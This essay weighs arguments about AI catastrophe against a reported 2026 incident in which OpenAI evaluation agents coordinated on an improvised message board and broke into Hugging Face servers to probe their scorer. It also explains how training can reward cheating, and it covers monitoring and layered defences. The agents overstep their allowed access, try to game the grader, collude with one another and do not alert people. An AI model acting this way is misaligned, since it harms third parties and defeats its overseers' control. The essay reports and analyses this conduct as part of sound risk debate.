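Andreessen thinks AI can't turn against people and that the danger comes from people who use it to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could cause a catastrophe by itself, but they consider this speculative. They would rather make society better at coping with shocks than restrict who has AI. The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank that generally favours new technology, published a third account, *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal in November 2026. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability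 that AI will destroy humanity.) The essay rejects talk of machines with their own motives but accepts that software without motives can do terrible damage. Its two writers admit they have no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic claims.

### Does a machine have to want anything?

In his 2023 essay for a16z, Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". A category error applies an idea to the wrong kind of thing, such as asking how much the number seven weighs. Andreessen argues that animals and people fight to survive because billions of years of evolution prepared them to. He says AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, so it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

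The premise about evolution is true, and it is a good answer to films in which robots hate their makers, but it shows only that AI lacks the drives that evolution produces. Training could still give a system something that works like a goal, so that it picks actions that lead to a particular result and tries others when those fail. A chess program, for example, will take a careless opponent's queen even though it doesn't want to win. A toaster is a poor comparison because it can't choose between actions.

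A little arithmetic shows how harmful behaviour could arise without any wish to harm. Suppose a company trains an agent to get the highest score it can, and a success is worth one point. An honest attempt succeeds with probability h and cheating succeeds with probability k. If the company detects cheating with probability d and then deducts c points, cheating gives a higher expected score when

k − dc > h

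If the task is impossible, h is zero. Cheating that works 20% of the time then has the higher expected value unless dc, the chance of detection times the penalty, is at least 0.2. With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be four times the value of success. The agent doesn't need to do this calculation, or to feel malice or fear, because training strengthens whatever behaviour has scored well.

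This reply removes Andreessen's reason for calling the danger impossible, but it doesn't show that the danger is large. To get from a program that cheats on a test to one that kills everybody, someone would have to argue that AI will become powerful enough to do it, that some goal it acquires in training will conflict badly with human life, and that people won't stop it in time.

Andreessen also objects that nobody can test the claim that AI will cause extinction. He asks what would falsify it and how anyone would know they were getting into a danger zone. Nobody can test the whole argument by experiment, but people can test parts of it, including whether agents use harmful methods that nobody asked for and whether they do so more often as they become more capable. If very capable agents stayed within their instructions even on impossible tasks, that would be evidence against the argument.

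Marc Andreessen also questions his opponents' motives, comparing some to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition and others to an apocalypse cult. Their motives don't determine whether their argument is right, and as an investor in AI companies, he is in a weak position to question them.

### What OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It used weaker safeguards than its products have, because it wanted to learn what the models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each intended to work alone and without internet access. No model had solved 198 of the tasks, and some of these were probably impossible.

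Many agents with such tasks looked for a way to cheat. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board they had improvised. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them then attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one.

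Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July, a day after one of its security tools detected unusual activity. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that one of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about the earlier sighting. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release.

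### What the agents seemed to be after

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that scored their work operated, and less to steal answers. The agents wrongly believed the program would reject a correct answer if they had got it in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and most of the agents already had an answer that would have earned full marks without the attack.

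The investigators also had AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts at the tasks. Another agent had assigned 25 of the 100 to the attack, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. When the AI had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or past attempts for about 30.

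The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this but reasoned that it should continue because its own task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Another called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered the plan manipulative, though it was probably taking part in the attack. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

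These findings are less certain than the numbers make them seem. The investigators had too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose copies made up about 5% of the attackers. They had no time to check its classification of motives carefully, and they warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. Finally, an agent's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acted.

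The evidence fits Andreessen's description of AI better than his conclusion. The agents showed no hatred of people. Some gave up their own chance of success to get information for others, which doesn't look like a struggle for survival. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But software that people had built and owned attacked a company without anyone telling it to, and was out of human control for several days.

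The incident also shows that at least part of the fear can be tested. OpenAI has since built a test of how often a model tries to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. That is a large improvement, but if the rate fell from one task in 100 to one in 10,000, a company that set a million such tasks should still expect 100 attempts.

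### Three ways to play the incident down

Breakthrough Journal argues that the agents learned to cheat because training rewarded cheating that OpenAI hadn't noticed, and that the attack followed when OpenAI gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a badly secured environment. OpenAI largely confirms this. It found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by probing systems they weren't meant to touch, and that they did so more often as training went on. Explaining how AI learned to do something harmful doesn't make the harm less worrying. If anything, this explanation is a reason for concern, because developers will keep training models by rewarding results and will keep missing some of the cheating.

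The essay also calls misalignment an incoherent idea. People describe AI as misaligned both when it follows instructions, such as a request to make a biological weapon, and when it ignores them, as OpenAI's agents did. And there is no single human will for AI to match, because people want different things. This is a good objection to loose talk of "human values", but it doesn't apply to the narrower definition that Narayanan and Kapoor use, in which misaligned AI acts against the intentions of its developer or user, not of humanity as a whole. By that definition, someone who gets AI to help with a weapon is misusing it, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were misaligned, because OpenAI didn't want the attack.

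Finally, the writers say that every well-known incident happened in tests meant to push models to their limits, much as test pilots push new aircraft to see when they will fail. They know of no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in models on the market with reasonable safeguards. The comparison is partly fair, but this test damaged somebody else's property. Companies also test and use their most capable models before selling them, so a record of safe products is only limited reassurance if the worst accidents happen before release.

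Archer (2026) and Nobel Suhendra argue in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay for the magazine Noema, that the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself, because it requires a machine with general intelligence to carry out a command so literally that it ruins the world. They argue that a generally intelligent machine would notice that its plan had become absurd and would question the command. They see language models as "plot extenders", which continue a story from within and can't step outside it. They therefore take incidents like the one at Hugging Face to show the limits of AI's generality, though they accept that AI still poses risks.

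The agents plausibly lacked judgment, but the contradiction holds only if "general intelligence" includes good judgment. An AI without it could be called "narrow" and still be superb at breaking into computers and persist for days. Highly intelligent people also pursue mad projects, sometimes after asking themselves whether they should. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote down the same question and carried on. Archer and Suhendra could answer that writing down a doubt isn't the same as taking it seriously. That may be true, but the harm to the people whose servers the agents broke into would be the same.

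### Would ordinary safeguards be enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to prevent most accidents because accidents are bad for business. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare developers of self-driving cars. Waymo reportedly had the strongest safety culture and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had notoriously lax safety practices and had to sell its self-driving unit. Where the market fails, Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to make companies bear the costs of their accidents, as regulators eventually did in mining, meatpacking and steamboat travel.

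Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to misalignment. In one thought experiment, someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it seizes the world's resources to do so. They reply that nobody would give such a system power over anything important until it had proved reliable in smaller jobs. If a robot sent to buy paperclips stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. They also think agents trained to pursue a single score over a long time would be more likely to be ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

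The Hugging Face attack supports parts of the optimistic view of catastrophic risk. The agents gained nothing from their work. An ordinary security alert exposed them, and OpenAI stopped training and running the main model responsible. OpenAI's technical report recommends standard precautions such as least privilege, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour.

Yet their argument assumes that AI gets power when people decide to grant it. These agents took access to Hugging Face that OpenAI had never given them. Training had earlier rewarded some of the same habits, so the smaller jobs had failed to remove them. Agents can also be both ineffective and dangerous. These ones gained nothing for themselves and still caused serious trouble for two companies.

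Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that ordinary incentives may fail if a company is so large that its mistakes could bring down much of society with it. An agent that controlled nearly every phone and laptop, for example, might destroy a catastrophic amount of data. They see this as a reason to prevent such concentration.

### Stopping misuse outside the model

Unlike accidents, misuse involves someone who means to do harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this will always be a weak defence because a model often can't tell what a request is for. A persuasive email might advertise a holiday or trick an employee into revealing a password, and the model has access only to the email, not to the attacker's plan. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad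 things.

The optimistic accounts would put the main defences where attacks arrive. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training all work against fraudulent messages, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Against biological weapons, they would restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment and screen purchases. These defences are a large part of what they mean by resilience. The term also covers early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a free press, so it includes more than recovery after an attack.

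Resilience works best against harms that are frequent, visible and small enough to survive. A bank that suffers a new kind of fraud can change its rules within days. But a virus can't be recalled once it is released, and it could spread for months before people had a vaccine. The value of resilience therefore depends a good deal on how much AI helps people make biological weapons that they couldn't make without it.

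### The biology trial

Narayanan and Kapoor say that dangerous information about biology is already online. AI could still increase the risk by explaining it, correcting mistakes and helping beginners with practical problems.

Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The 153 novices attempted tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. About 5.2% of those with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

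This is reassuring, but less than it first appears, because those percentages represent only about four and five people. The trial could have detected only a very large effect on its main measure. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have moderately reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

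The trial supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model's knowledge of a subject doesn't necessarily give its user a practical skill. It is much weaker evidence about experts, who already have the skill and might need help with only one difficult step. The models it tested are also out of date. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, is more worrying. The company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although the model hadn't reached the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

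The two findings don't contradict each other, because the trial studied beginners and the system card is about people with money and expertise. A developer's assessment of its own product is also weaker evidence than a randomised trial, since the developer could play down a danger or overstate its model's abilities. A new trial with 2026 models would be very useful, but to measure a modest effect well it would need many more participants, or tasks that more of them could finish.

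### When attackers gain faster than defenders

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI often helps defenders more than attackers, at least in cybersecurity. A software company can use it to find and repair flaws in a program before release, while an attacker has to wait for the program to come out. Google has used language models in this way to test open-source software. If companies trained AI to refuse all requests to look for flaws, defenders would lose its help, but determined attackers could still train their own models.

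The advantage is smaller for software that people already use, because defenders still have to repair the flaws they find. Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a newly published flaw into an attack, and a hospital needs 40 days to install the repair. The hospital is exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the hospital's to 20, the hospital is exposed for 19 days, even though it installs the repair twice as fast. Attackers gain more from AI than defenders do when attacking is mostly computation and repair involves budgets, meetings and old machines that are risky to switch off.

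Persistence matters as well. OpenAI warns that attackers will build groups of agents like the ones in July, and it recommends several independent layers of defence. If each of three layers stops 90% of attacks and their failures are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets through all three. But if agents can make 1,000 separate attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

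The defender then needs to notice the early failures and respond, which takes constant monitoring by people or machines. Large technology companies can probably afford this, unlike most small hospitals. Public money for small hospitals' defences would improve resilience more than generally encouraging them to adopt AI.

In biology, an attacker also has to do slow physical work, which gives governments a chance to control supplies and discover the plot. But if they miss it, defenders may need vaccines, factories and the cooperation of millions of people.

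### Why restriction can concentrate power

If defence is so hard, governments might do better to keep the most capable models away from most people. They could license developers, control chip exports or ban the release of models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation and oppose it, partly because they doubt it would work. They argue that the necessary knowledge has already spread, training costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore a licensing law.

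They also object that restriction, even if it worked, would leave a few licensed companies with less competition and more influence over everyone who depended on them. If most businesses used the same two or three models, a single flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. The Hugging Face attack is a small example of this danger. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, and over 90% of a group already on the message board quickly joined in. Restriction would also mean that only the companies' own researchers had the deep access that some safety research requires.

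Ball's fear that a few people could control a state's automated soldiers and officials strengthens this objection. Restriction would protect the public from many weak attackers by giving a few organisations abilities that nobody else could match. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who those organisations are and who can hold them to account.

But making powerful AI widely available is also risky. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that competition and open models, which strengthen society if AI is a normal technology, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend such measures cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. This advice is hard to apply to a published model, because its developer can't recall the copies if the danger turns out to be greater than expected.

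A temporary restriction might avoid some of these problems. A developer could let hospitals, banks and software companies use a new model to repair their systems before it released the model to everyone. If open models trail the best ones by about three months, these defenders would have roughly that long. Someone would still have to choose the defenders. The developer might well favour its own customers or country, so an independent body should probably choose them.

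### Can anyone put a number on it?

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is a poor way to make policy to multiply the probability of an AI catastrophe by the harm it would do, as many people who fear AI do. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules and the cards, but nobody has a comparable basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Estimates are therefore personal judgments, which may differ by a factor of 10 or 100.

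Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative because they think the risk may turn out to be zero once people know more. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast both cases with nuclear war, where much of the uncertainty comes from events that nobody can foresee.

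They also argue that a liberal government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and should prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, whoever turns out to be right. That is sensible advice about early warning systems and whistleblowers, but it can't settle whether to slow AI down. Delay might be harmful if the danger is imaginary, and haste might be disastrous if it is real, so a government has to choose between them even if it declines to estimate the risk.

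An essay in Breakthrough Journal objects to the focus on extinction. It criticises a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people or more. The essay is surely right that governments should try to prevent this whether or not anyone would survive. But the value of delay depends heavily on whether a catastrophe is permanent.

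### What a year's delay is worth

A simple illustration shows what someone would have to believe to favour a delay. Suppose advanced AI would bring 40 years of benefits, each year as valuable as the last. A catastrophe would forfeit all 40, and a delay of one year would forfeit one. If p is the chance of catastrophe without the delay and q is the chance with it, the delay pays when

40 × (p − q) > 1

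So the delay has to reduce the risk by more than 2.5 percentage points. The calculation doesn't require an exact value for p, which partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint. On these assumptions, anyone who puts the total risk below 2.5% can't justify even a one-year delay, because a delay can't remove more risk than there is. Andreessen thinks there is no risk of AI turning on people, so that risk gives him no reason to consider a delay. But he accepts the danger of misuse, which a delay might reduce.

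The 40-year figure includes only the benefits of AI, but a catastrophe that killed people would also take away everything else they had. If an ordinary year of life is worth four times as much as the benefits AI adds to it, the total loss is equivalent to 200 years of AI's benefits, and a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than half a percentage point. But a delay might not reduce the risk, or might even increase it, if only the most careful developers observed it.

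*Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, estimates how many future people could live if humanity settled other parts of the universe. Even on his cautious assumptions, each second of delay in settlement forfeits the chance of about 100 trillion lives. Bostrom nevertheless concludes that preventing extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses only a tiny fraction of what is possible, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculates that reducing the risk of such a permanent loss by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

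The same formula gives very different thresholds as the future at stake gets longer:

| Benefits that a catastrophe would forfeit | Reduction in risk that would justify a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| 40 years | 2.5 percentage points |
| 1,000 years | 0.1 percentage points |
| 1 billion years | 0.0000001 percentage points |

The last row depends on two large assumptions: that creating additional happy people is as good as benefiting people who already exist, which many philosophers reject, and that the catastrophe is permanent. Almost everyone would call a war that killed a billion people a catastrophe, but if civilisation recovered within a few centuries, the loss would be tiny on a scale of a billion years. No one can detect a change in risk as small as the last row requires, either. At that scale, the years lost to a delay hardly matter, and the important question is whether the delay would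 make people safer at all.

Bostrom returned to the subject in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), this time counting only people who are already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that would otherwise be fatal, because everyone now living will die without some great advance in medicine. Suppose people have about 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could keep them as healthy as young adults, so that they lived for about 1,400 more. If the only alternative were never to build it, they would live longer on average as long as

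(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any chance of catastrophe below about 97%. That startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would only double people's remaining lives to 80 years, the limit would fall to 50%.

A comparison with never is also much less useful than a comparison with next year. If everyone's chance of dying in the next 12 months is m, a year's delay costs each person that chance of missing the benefits. It gives people longer lives on average, ignoring the ordinary year they gain, when

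p − q > m × (1 − q)

About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, so if the risk of catastrophe is fairly low, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces that risk by at least about 0.75 percentage points. This threshold is lower than in the 40-year illustration, even though the promised benefits are far greater, because a catastrophe would also mean losing those benefits. The threshold rises steeply with age. An 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying this year might want a reduction of nearly ten percentage points before agreeing to wait, while a healthy 20-year-old might accept a tenth of a point.

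Bostrom's own models also include factors such as how quickly safety improves and how much better life would become. In many of them, the best course is to move fairly quickly until the technology is nearly ready, then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. For instance, a pause that bound only the most cautious companies would deprive those 85-year-olds of their chance and leave the work to less cautious developers.
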